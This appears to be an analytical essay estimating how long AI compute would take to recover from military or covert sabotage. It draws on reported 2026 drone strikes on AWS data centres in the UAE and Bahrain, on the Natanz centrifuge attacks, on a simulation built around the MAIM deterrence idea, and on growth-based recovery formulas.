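AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that a failure in one zone should not spread to the others. The UAE region has three zones. The first strike came at about 4.30 pm local time on 1 March. AWS's public log of service problems (AWS, 2026) first described a power fault, and later that day said that "objects" had hit a data centre and started a fire. The fire brigade then cut off both the mains supply and the generators. Amazon would not at first confirm that an Iranian attack was the cause, according to 404 Media's *Amazon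 data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

A second UAE zone and one in Bahrain lost power the next morning. AWS then said for the first time that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that another had struck close to a third, in Bahrain (Bloomberg Law, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). It reported structural damage, disrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from fighting the fires.

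Losing the second UAE zone did more harm than losing the first. The region's main storage service can survive the complete loss of one zone, and it kept working normally through the night of 1 March. With two zones down, it failed often, and customers could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the region.

### How long the sites have been out

AWS's forecasts of the recovery time grew from hours to months. The table follows them through the company's log.

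| Date (2026) | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | "Multiple hours" | Not yet hit |
| 2 March | At least a day | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months | Several months |
| 15 September | Data and machines in one zone unrecoverable; work continues on the other two | Everything held only in Bahrain unrecoverable; next update in early 2027 |
| Mid-November | Still listed as disrupted | Still listed as disrupted |

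After the 2021 blackout at Natanz, intelligence officials made the opposite mistake, forecasting a recovery at least twice as long as the real one. They were assessing the plant from outside. Although AWS was assessing its own data centres, firefighters and damaged buildings limited what its engineers could see, and more damage followed.

Most of the later damage was in Bahrain. AWS says a second zone there was disrupted in April, although customers had noticed problems from 23 March. In the UAE, Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counted 37 disrupted services at the end of April. Amazon told the newspaper that its new recovery forecast still related to the March damage. By then, AWS had stopped billing customers for the UAE region.

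Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) describes the September announcement as a failure to bring the sites back, which is accurate for Bahrain. In the UAE, AWS gave up on the contents of one zone but said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure. By mid-November, more than eight months had passed without either region being restored.

### How long customers took to move

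Some customers lost almost nothing. MongoDB, a database company that runs its service partly on AWS, wrote in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that databases with copies in several regions might see little or no effect. Other customers had to move, and how long that took depended on where they went and how soon they started.

Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) gives the clearest timeline. Kong sells software that manages traffic between other companies' applications. It saw its first errors about 40 minutes after the strike on 1 March and decided to move its Middle East service to Bahrain. On the afternoon of 2 March it expected to finish within a few hours, but two hours later some of the AWS services it depended on in Bahrain were not responding. By the morning of 3 March it had moved everything, and nearly all of it worked. That took about 40 hours, though some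 addresses still pointed to the failed region until 5 March.

Then Bahrain, the nearest backup site, which was exposed to the same attacker, failed too. Kong reported rising errors there on 23 March and an outage of unknown length on 2 April, and told its customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States.

On 2 March, MongoDB had told its customers they could move to another region, add copies of the database elsewhere, or wait for repairs. By 1 April, customers who had waited in Bahrain could no longer move their databases or add copies elsewhere. Nobody could run a database there or restore one from a backup, and there was no way to recover data held only in Bahrain.

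On 15 September AWS wrote that most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. In an undated statement on Bahrain, Amazon said the same of "a large number" of customers. Neither statement gives the time a typical customer took. Among the known cases, some customers had no interruption, Kong took two days, and others lost data permanently.

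Some services came back without any repairs. By 3 March AWS had changed its software so that UAE customers could store new files and read them back, but files from before the attack still depended on the damaged equipment.

Status pages are a poor source for recovery times because companies sometimes mark incidents as resolved before they are over. On 3 September, MongoDB marked its incident as resolved to tidy the page, while noting that the problem "actually remains ongoing". CloudAMQP, which hosts messaging software, also labels its *AWS region me-central-1 outage* (2026) "resolved", but in May it had only stopped posting updates until the regions fully recovered.

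The lost output was too small to see in Amazon's overall results. Haranas reports that AWS took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its Bahrain region was down and its UAE region was badly impaired. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion that year, mostly on new infrastructure. Restoration was very slow at the damaged sites, but the company's total capacity kept growing. Iran's programme showed the same pattern after the assembly hall explosion.

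### Why this is weak evidence about AI training

The damaged regions were general cloud sites. AWS's list of disrupted services includes two for AI work, SageMaker and Bedrock, but the company has not said how many accelerators (the specialised chips used to train and run AI models) it had there or how many it lost. Nobody outside the company can tell whether fire and water destroyed the servers or mostly the equipment around them.

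Kong's 40 hours are also a poor guide to how fast an AI developer could move. A company like Kong needs ordinary servers, which AWS has in many regions, whereas a large training run needs thousands of accelerators working together in one place. A developer that lost them would have to find another cluster that size with nothing important running on it. Even for ordinary servers, AWS warned on 1 March that demand in the surviving UAE zones was causing delays and that customers might have to accept a different type of machine. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions resells AWS services, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is.

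In other ways a training run would be easier to move. It doesn't have to be close to its users. The developer can also resume it elsewhere from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, though a checkpoint kept only in Bahrain would now be gone.

The eight months are weak evidence of how fast a company could rebuild in peacetime. AWS cited the safety of its staff and coordination with local authorities among the reasons for delay, and in early March it called the situation in the region unpredictable. Bahrain was damaged again while engineers were still repairing the earlier damage. AWS could also serve most of these customers from elsewhere, so it had little reason to rush repairs in a war zone. A developer whose main cluster had burned down would have far more reason to rebuild fast, and might do so at a different site.

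### A model of strikes on AI compute

A public simulation of attacks on AI data centres and chip factories estimates how long a country would need to recover from much larger losses. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that a state will sabotage a rival's projects if it sees the rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that fear of this could restrain everyone. Most critics have asked whether such a threat would be believed. The simulation's author built it to examine the same idea by estimating how much time an attack would gain.

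It works in four steps:

1. It sets a target, the amount of effective compute needed to train a particular kind of AI, such as one better than any human AI researcher. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles it.
2. It forecasts how much compute the United States and China will have. China's share starts at about 14% of the world total and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the US will partly close off imports, smuggling and rented access abroad.
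3. It forecasts how fast algorithms will improve. More compute for research makes them improve faster, with diminishing returns.
4. It removes some of the compute on a chosen date, runs the forecast again and compares when the two versions reach the target.

The result is a counterfactual delay, the quantity that was hardest to estimate for Natanz. The table gives the results in outline.

| What the attack destroys | Delay |
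|---|---|
| 50 to 90% of installed compute, once | Very short |
| Chip factories only | Up to nearly ten times longer, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both, once | Similar at its longest, and holds up better for late attacks |
| Both, then 90% of all new compute, indefinitely | Longest |

The overall range is about one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario gains more than three.

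Destroying installed compute achieves little because the country is expected to add more each year than it did the year before, so most of the compute that matters hasn't been built yet. Losing the chip factories does more damage for the same reason. In the most extreme scenario, the factories lose at least 90% of their output and the attacker destroys 90% of what they still make, so at most about one planned chip in a hundred is put to use. Even then, research continues on the hardware that survived the first strike, and the algorithms keep improving.

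A late attack on the factories gains little, because the target country has already installed most of the chips it needs. By the author's account, an attacker would therefore have to choose between acting before there is much evidence that powerful AI is coming and acting after most of the benefit has gone. China would also hurt itself by attacking the factories that supply the United States, because it relies heavily on American-designed chips.

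### The assumptions that matter most

The damaged country's response has the largest effect. In one version, the government takes nine tenths of the surviving compute and of any built later, and gives it to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the delay from a single attack on both data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the leading company can end up further ahead than it would have been without the attack.

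A rough calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the leading company owns a quarter of the country's compute and uses 63% of it for research, with the other 37% serving customers, which is the simulation's initial split. About 16% of national compute is then working on the company's research. If an attack destroys 80% of the total and the government hands over nine tenths of the rest, the company has 18%. (The quarter is an invented figure. With a larger share, the company would gain less.)

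But the comparison is only right if the government would otherwise have left the compute where it was. If it would have pooled the compute anyway, the attack takes the company from 90% to 18%, a fivefold loss. The author thinks the fears that could lead to an attack would also push governments towards pooling, so this second case is a serious possibility. Much of the reported offset could then disappear.

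Pooling may also be harder than it is in the simulation, where it happens in the same month as the attack. The surviving machines would be at many sites, of different makes and ages, and already in use by hospitals, banks and other customers. AWS's experience in the UAE suggests that a company can hit unexpected obstacles even when moving ordinary work between its own data centres.

Another weakness of the simulation is its assumption that construction continues on schedule. The author concedes that investors and insurers would probably avoid data centres that are being bombed, but thinks the government might pay instead. If it didn't, the delay would be longer. Amazon's spending after the March strikes mildly supports the assumption, but Amazon lost a small part of its network in two small countries, and most of its new sites are far from the war.

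The estimates also assume that AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves, so algorithms improve very quickly near the end. A country can then reach the target with fewer chips, which shortens any delay. If large experiments turn out to be essential, losing chips would slow algorithmic progress more than the simulation assumes, and the delays would be longer.

Finally, the simulated attacks destroy only compute. Losing power supplies, data or experienced staff would add to the delay. In the model by Vićić and colleagues, by contrast, the attack destroys nothing. Neither model includes retaliation, though attacks on dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that would slow AI on both sides for reasons unrelated to lost chips.

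### Checking the model against observed cases

Nobody can test the forecasts directly, but Natanz allows a partial check of the method. The simulation has no repairs or spares, so capacity recovers only through planned additions. Suppose the April 2021 blackout had permanently destroyed 15 IR-1 cascades and nothing else, and Iran had added only the cascades it did add by November. At the outputs used earlier, capacity in November would have been about 7,800 SWU a year, compared with 7,900 before the attack. By this method Iran would have needed about seven months to recover. It actually needed three and a half to four and a half, because it had thousands of old machines to install.

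So the method overestimated the delay where the target had plenty of spares. The strikes on Amazon's data centres suggest that the error could be smaller for data centres, since AWS could not recover what was in one UAE zone and is replacing equipment rather than drawing on spares. AWS relied on its capacity in other regions. A company can do that when it loses a few sites out of many, but if an attacker destroyed 90% of a country's compute, there would be almost nowhere to move the work.

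The Amazon case shows effects that the simulation had to leave out. Firefighting can do damage of its own, a nearby backup site can fail within weeks, and data may be lost for good when the owner keeps no distant copy. The case can't show how much later an AI developer would reach a given capability, since nobody knows of an important training run that depended on those buildings. The simulation estimates that delay at one to five years, but only for losses far larger than anyone has observed, so the figure depends on the author's forecasts of growth and software progress.

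The models and the reports of real damage agree more closely on where work moves after an attack. The simulation's author expects an attacked country to move its surviving projects into hardened sites under military control. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres, similar to Iran's decision to rebuild its assembly hall inside a mountain.

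## Which features of the Natanz recoveries carry over to AI compute

Some people who expect states to sabotage AI projects cite Iran as a precedent. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a standoff between rival states, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The methods they describe range from covert interference, which they compare with Stuxnet, to open attacks on data centres.

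Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered critics by calling MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote this three months after American bombers hit Natanz, so the comparison covers both sabotage and bombing. Iran lost months of output at most to Stuxnet and the blackout, whereas the bombing appears to have stopped enrichment altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can reach agreements they can verify.

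*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists the cyberattacks on Iran as a precedent, alongside Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American sabotage of North Korea's. Such precedents are better evidence that states will attempt sabotage than of how much time sabotage gains.

The doubters mostly accept that sabotage would slow an AI project, but they expect the delay to be short. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that sabotage "only likely delays, not denies". In the tabletop exercises it describes, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that companies can rebuild data centres and move training to other sites.

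Natanz can help show how long sabotage would delay AI compute only where AI compute shares the features that determined how fast Iran recovered. The table compares seven of these features.

| Feature | Natanz | AI compute | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare machines | 10,000 or more old centrifuges in storage in 2021 | Few idle chips, but many on their way into service | Partly |
| Replacements | Sanctions and a shortage of special steel | A commercial market with long queues | Fails for the US, partly holds for China |
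| Effect of a power cut | Broke perhaps 2,500 IR-1s | Servers restart and training resumes | Fails |
| Finished work | Enriched uranium survived the attacks | Model weights survive if there is a distant copy | Carries over, with limits |
| Number of sites | One main plant | Dozens of large sites | Fails for a country, partly holds for a company |
| Outside counts | IAEA inspectors, every few months | No public inspection | Fails |
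| Rebuilding somewhere safer | Mountain hall unfinished after five years | No developer has had to try | Unknown |

### Spares

After the blackout, Iran restored its capacity in about four months, mostly with old centrifuges from storage. There is no sign that any AI company keeps a comparable store of accelerators. A chip in a warehouse earns nothing and soon falls behind newer ones. Demand is also strong. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% by May 2026.

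Teams that run large training jobs keep spares, but only for ordinary failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes reserving a few GPUs at Meta to replace ones that fail. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a job with tens of thousands of GPUs has too few spare machines to replace all of its GPUs.

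The closest equivalent to Iran's spare centrifuges is the stock of chips that have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one, so between a fifth and two fifths of the total may have been awaiting installation. By comparison, 57% of the centrifuges installed at Natanz in August 2010 were not enriching.

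Installing chips can be quick. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it took about three months, and by the end of that year it took weeks. But chips waiting to be installed already have owners, and they may be waiting because no building with enough power is ready. A company that lost a data centre would lose the building and its power supply, whereas Iran still had its centrifuge halls.

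Chips that other people are using are a much larger reserve. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running, that leaves at least 8 million, more than 15 times as many as the largest single site had then. Epoch AI also finds that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI compute, so a government would need to approach only a few owners to reassign much of it.

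A developer can also rent replacement compute. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of a rival's data centre, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a newer one. The price was up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Iran did not have this option, because nobody would have rented it centrifuges at any price.

Renting compute helps the developer that lost its chips far more than it helps the country, because it moves compute from one user to another without restoring the national total. Iran, in contrast, increased its number of working centrifuges by installing ones it had in storage.

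### Replacements

Iran made its own centrifuges but had to import some of the materials, and a shortage of special steel limited how many it could build. An American AI developer instead has to queue with other buyers for chips, and for large transformers and other electrical equipment that manufacturers build to order.

Whole data centres go up quickly compared with Natanz. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to a working site at under two years for the largest ones. That is a rough upper limit on the time needed to replace a destroyed one, provided that the owner gets chips and power as quickly as in a normal year. If many sites were hit at once, their owners would be competing for the same equipment, which could slow rebuilding.

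Iran's assembly hall is more like an advanced chip factory than a data centre. Both the hall and the factory are specialised buildings with few or no substitutes, and losing one doesn't affect the machines already running. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years". Natanz is consistent with this, since the replacement hall was still unfinished more than five years after the explosion.

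China's position is more like Iran's, because American export controls limit the chips it can buy. Some seem to get in anyway, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes a gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records for 2024 and 2025 that fits about $3 billion of smuggled chips. China also makes its own chips, but on a much smaller scale. A large data centre in Inner Mongolia that Huawei equipped with its own chips has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese developer that lost a cluster of imported chips might therefore wait much longer for new ones than an American developer would. It would still be better placed than Iran, which had no large domestic industry to fall back on.

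### Power cuts and checkpoints

The 2021 blackout damaged centrifuges because, as they slow down without power, they pass through speeds at which they shake themselves apart. Servers usually start again when the power returns.

Two outages at commercial data centres tested this in 2026. In February a site run by Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, lost power, and 246 GPU servers and the main network switches rebooted. Engineers reported restoring the network that links the servers, according to the company log reproduced in Pingoru's *Lambda GPU Cloud incident* (2026). In July a power and cooling failure put a Google Cloud zone in the Netherlands out of action for 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026), a Russian report. That was too little time for any company to replace thousands of broken machines.

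A failure in London in October came closest to what happened at Natanz, because the zone lost both its mains supply and its generators. According to *Google Cloud* (2026), in the German magazine speicherguide.de, the generators never started because faulty control logic misread a voltage signal. Restoring the storage systems took extra time, and the zones that took over the work became overloaded. Both problems were much milder than the broken rotors at Natanz.

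Power failures can still be serious. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that around one in ten operators said their most recent outage had serious or severe effects. But most of the harm is to customers who needed the service at that moment. A training run has no such customers, and to resume it needs a recent checkpoint and enough working machines.

Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as an example of the interval between checkpoints, and they have built a system that saves one after every training step. With a 30-minute interval, a run hit by a 15-hour outage would lose about 15 and a half hours, plus the time to restart. The main training of Meta's Llama 3 took 54 days, so losing 15 and a half hours would have lengthened it by a little over 1%. Iran lost six weeks to two months of output because of the Natanz blackout.

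Large training runs resemble a hall of IR-1s only in being built to survive constant breakdowns. During Llama 3's training on about 16,000 GPUs, hardware failed roughly every 2.8 hours. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that at 100,000 GPUs something fails every 18 minutes. Normally one failure stops the whole job, and restarting from a checkpoint takes up to 10 minutes at that scale, so the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time.

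The remedy is to divide the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that train the same model on different data and regularly combine their results. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others keep training. This cut the stoppage from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80%. Similarly, the valves at Natanz isolated a failing IR-1 so that the rest of its cascade could keep running.

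Salpekar and colleagues tested their system on 98,000 GPUs, but only against ordinary failures. Nobody has published a test of losing a whole building. Some recovery is plausible, because a cluster of that size has to span several buildings and their design keeps each replica within a single building. The buildings are close together, though, so a large enough attack on the site would hit them all.

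Checkpoints also help less when something corrupts the training without stopping it. On a 32,000-GPU job, Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took several days. After such an error, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before it began and repeat the training since then. If the corruption goes unnoticed for ten days, the developer loses those ten days of training as well as the time spent finding the cause.

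MIRI's essay argues that developers would probably notice interference long before the end of training because they track a model's performance so closely. That seems right for large effects. Stuxnet stayed hidden for about a year, but the operators at Natanz were watching falsified readings and already expected IR-1s to break. A developer that kept only its most recent checkpoints would be much more exposed than one that also kept older ones.

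### Uranium in stock and saved weights

As far as anyone outside Iran knows, Iran's enriched uranium survived every attack on the plants that made it, which is why the 2025 bombing did so little to delay a bomb. A trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are also a finished product, and they are easier to protect than uranium because a company can keep copies on several continents.

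However, the copies have to exist. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that, according to Amazon, the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand. An important model is unlikely to have just one copy, but the checkpoints of an unfinished run are often terabytes, and a developer might store them only near the cluster for speed.

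Existing model weights help less with training the next model than low-enriched uranium helps with making weapon-grade material. Enriching uranium to 5% takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach weapon grade. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has been growing four to five times a year, so last year's model took at most a quarter of the compute that this year's will need. That compute carries over only if the developer can build directly on the old model, and developers often start from scratch.

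Running a model also takes a lot of hardware. One cascade of IR-6 centrifuges could finish enriching Iran's 60% uranium in about seven months, but a company with its weights intact and one building's worth of chips could serve only a fraction of its users or run only a fraction of its AI researchers. So an attack on compute leaves the existing model intact but limits how much anyone can use it and delays the next one.

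### One plant or many sites

In 2010 nearly all of Iran's enrichment took place at Natanz. Even in November 2021, after Iran had brought its second plant at Fordow into use, the underground halls at Natanz had more than three quarters of the country's capacity. No AI data centre is nearly as important to the United States. The largest site at the end of 2025 had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 2% of all the chips sold worldwide by then. (These single-site figures come from a table by Epoch AI, which also lists each site's users.)

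A single company can be much more concentrated. At the end of 2025:

- OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest site listed as serving it, which it shared with Microsoft, had about 370,000, or 22% of that.
- xAI had 600,000 to 700,000, with about 550,000 of them in two data centres in the same city. That is at least 79%.

By early June 2026 the six listed sites Anthropic used had about 2 million between them, with about a third of that at the largest. Anthropic depended on the largest site for more than that share to the extent that it shared two of the smaller sites with other companies, and for less to the extent that it also rents from Google and others. OpenAI could lose its biggest site and keep most of its compute. At the end of 2025, xAI's compute was about as concentrated as Iran's enrichment.

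MIRI uses Stuxnet to argue that an attack would reach only part of the hardware, since the worm "likely only affected 11% of the centrifuges it could have". That figure looks like the roughly 1,000 lost centrifuges divided by the 8,692 installed, many of which were not spinning and could not have broken. The losses were about 17% of the 5,904 centrifuges spinning in November 2009, and they were concentrated in 11 cascades of one module. So the worm did more damage in the cascades it hit than MIRI's 11% implies.

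The rest of MIRI's argument is stronger. MIRI points out that different organisations use different kinds of AI hardware, so an attack designed for one cluster may not work on another. Stuxnet's speed attack likewise targeted only two makes of frequency converter. Anthropic alone trains and runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. However, the machines within one building are mostly alike.

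AI compute may become less concentrated. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many locations will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing AI. So far, compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than the world total has grown. The largest site's share of all the chips sold rose from about 1.5% at the end of 2024 to about 2.4% a year later.

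The technical obstacle to spreading compute across sites is slow communication. In Meta's cluster, a message between GPUs in different buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack, even though the buildings are neighbours. Salpekar and colleagues can work around this because their replicas exchange results only after each batch of data. If someone makes that work equally well between cities, a developer's largest site will matter less and Natanz will be an even worse guide to AI compute.

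### Counting the damage

The estimates of delay at Natanz depend on inspectors who counted cascades on site. No agency inspects AI data centres or publishes what runs in them. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's database, which draws on satellite images and building permits. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

After an attack on a data centre, satellite images would show a burned building, as they did at Natanz in July 2020, but not whether the chips inside had survived. Nobody outside the company would know what it had been training there. *Against racing to AGI* describes the risk that a state will attack the wrong data centre, believing that its rival's most advanced system is in training there. An attacker who made that mistake might also wrongly believe that it had delayed its rival by several months.

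Cloud companies publish logs of their outages, so outsiders can often measure time to restore. Counterfactual delay is much harder to judge, because AI developers announce buildings years ahead but seldom say when they will train a particular model or with how much compute. Iran, by contrast, declared its planned cascades to the IAEA.

Hendrycks and Khoja want rival states to accept verification, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Such verification would do for AI compute some of what IAEA inspections did for Natanz. Without it, forecasts of delay are likely to be even less accurate than those made about Iran.

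### Rebuilding somewhere safer

Iran lengthened the delay from losing its assembly hall by choosing to rebuild it inside a mountain. A developer whose data centre had been attacked might also want to put the next one underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be very hard because the largest data centres are enormous and give off a lot of heat, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says it would add years. Wildeford and Delaney think a sufficiently motivated military project could still do it.

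If both are right, an attack's largest effect could come from the owner's caution. But Iran had a temporary hall and time to spare. A developer in a race might well rebuild on the surface, add guards and air defences, and accept the risk. Amazon's continued spending after the drone strikes is weak evidence for this, but no developer has yet had to make that choice.

### How growth shortens the recovery

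Iran's enrichment capacity doubled in the two years to November 2021. AI compute grows much faster, which would speed recovery considerably even without repairs.

Suppose a country's compute doubles every d months and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the total after t months is the planned total minus the part that the attack destroyed. In units of the compute before the attack, that is 2^(t/d) − f. It gets back to 1, the old level, when 2^(t/d) = 1 + f, so

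time to regain the old level = d × log2(1 + f).

Without the attack, the country would have passed its old level of compute by then, so it is still behind. The lag, meaning how many months earlier it would have had the same compute, is −d × log2(1 − f × 2^(−t/d)). The lag shrinks over time because the lost chips become a smaller share of the total.

The other case is that growth restarts from the smaller base. The total is then (1 − f) × 2^(t/d), and the country stays behind its old path by the same number of months indefinitely:

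lasting lag = d × log2(1/(1 − f)).

The table uses nine months for d, the doubling time, which is about the best current figure. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the installed total tends towards the same growth rate. Epoch AI's figure for growth in compute capacity over the past year, 2.6 times, gives almost the same doubling time.

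| Share of compute lost | Months to regain the old level, deliveries as planned | Lag left after 18 months, deliveries as planned | Lasting lag, growth from the smaller base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 3.3 | 30 |

All these numbers are proportional to d. In January 2026 Epoch AI still reported a doubling time of seven months, which would give about 4 and 7 months for a loss of half, instead of 5 and 9. Epoch AI also sees weak signs that growth is slowing further, which would make recovery take longer.

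Planned additions replace lost capacity sooner when growth is faster. If 15 cascades of IR-1s broke in the 2021 blackout, the underground plant lost about 29% of its capacity. With a doubling time of 24 months, planned additions alone would have taken nearly nine months to replace that. At AI compute's doubling time, they would take a little over three months, less than Iran took even with its spares.

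Applied to real sites, the formula gives very short recovery times for a country. Losing the world's largest site at the end of 2025 would have set the global total back by nine or ten days. A single company would lose a larger share of its compute, but it may also be growing faster. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, doubling about every six months. A company growing at that rate that lost half its compute would regain its old level in three and a half months if its deliveries continued. If it had to grow from the smaller base, it would stay six months behind where it would have been.

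The case where deliveries continue is too optimistic if the attack destroyed the buildings and power connections that the new chips were going to use, or if investors stopped paying for new sites. It is too pessimistic for a company that can rent compute. The smaller-base case suits a company whose growth depends on revenue from the chips it has just lost, but not a country with intact chip factories, which would keep producing at the planned rate however many data centres were destroyed. For most attacks on data centres alone, the delay is probably closer to the first two columns of months than to the last.

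Neither case covers an attack on the factories. If deliveries stopped for m months and growth then resumed at its old pace, compute would lag by m months, even if the attack destroyed no installed chips. After nine months without deliveries, compute would be half what it would otherwise have been, and after 18 months a quarter. Fast growth makes this kind of attack more damaging, while it makes the loss of existing chips less damaging. Iran could have gone two years without new centrifuges before falling that far behind its own path.

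All the formulas describe compute, and AI progress may lag by more or less than compute does. Researchers keep improving algorithms on the chips that remain. A company can also drop customers or smaller projects to keep its most important run going, so it may finish the next model on time even after losing a third of its chips. But a run that needs 100,000 GPUs in one place can't use 100,000 scattered ones, so a company could regain its old total and still have nowhere to train its largest model.

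### What a few months are worth in a close race

The governments that sabotaged Natanz wanted time for sanctions and diplomacy. They were not racing Iran to enrich uranium, and a month of delay was worth about as much to them in 2010 as in 2011. Two countries competing to build the most capable AI would judge a delay by comparing it with the lead one had over the other.

That distance may be short. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI found a similar gap in hacking ability, where the best model with openly available weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If the leader lost half its compute and had to grow from the smaller base, the nine-month lag in the table would be longer than its lead. The trailing country would not necessarily overtake it, because models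 depend on more than compute, but it could, which was not possible at Natanz.

Wildeford and Delaney used the small gap to argue that neither country was likely to gain a decisive advantage. In a comment under their essay, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* replied that a gap that is small in months can still be large in capability if progress accelerates. Suppose AI systems take over AI research and the leader makes ten months' worth of today's progress every month. Stopping it for two months would then deny it 20 months' worth of today's progress, instead of two.

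The delay in that example is still two months. It depends on how fast the owner can get power, chips and a recent checkpoint into one place, and these don't take longer to restore when the research becomes more valuable. If anything, the owner would work faster and pay more, and its government would be more willing to take chips from other users.

The gain also depends on who else loses time. In the exercises MIRI describes, the two countries sabotaged each other. If each loses three months, the gap between them in months stays the same, and both reach superintelligence later. That would suit someone who wants time for safety research but not a country trying to catch up. An attack would help the attacker only as long as the other side didn't retaliate in kind.

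A month of delay is worth most to an attacker when AI is close to doing its own research, but in the simulation of lost compute, that is when destroying chips delays a country least. MIRI says the final stage could go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years, long enough for an attack to interrupt it.
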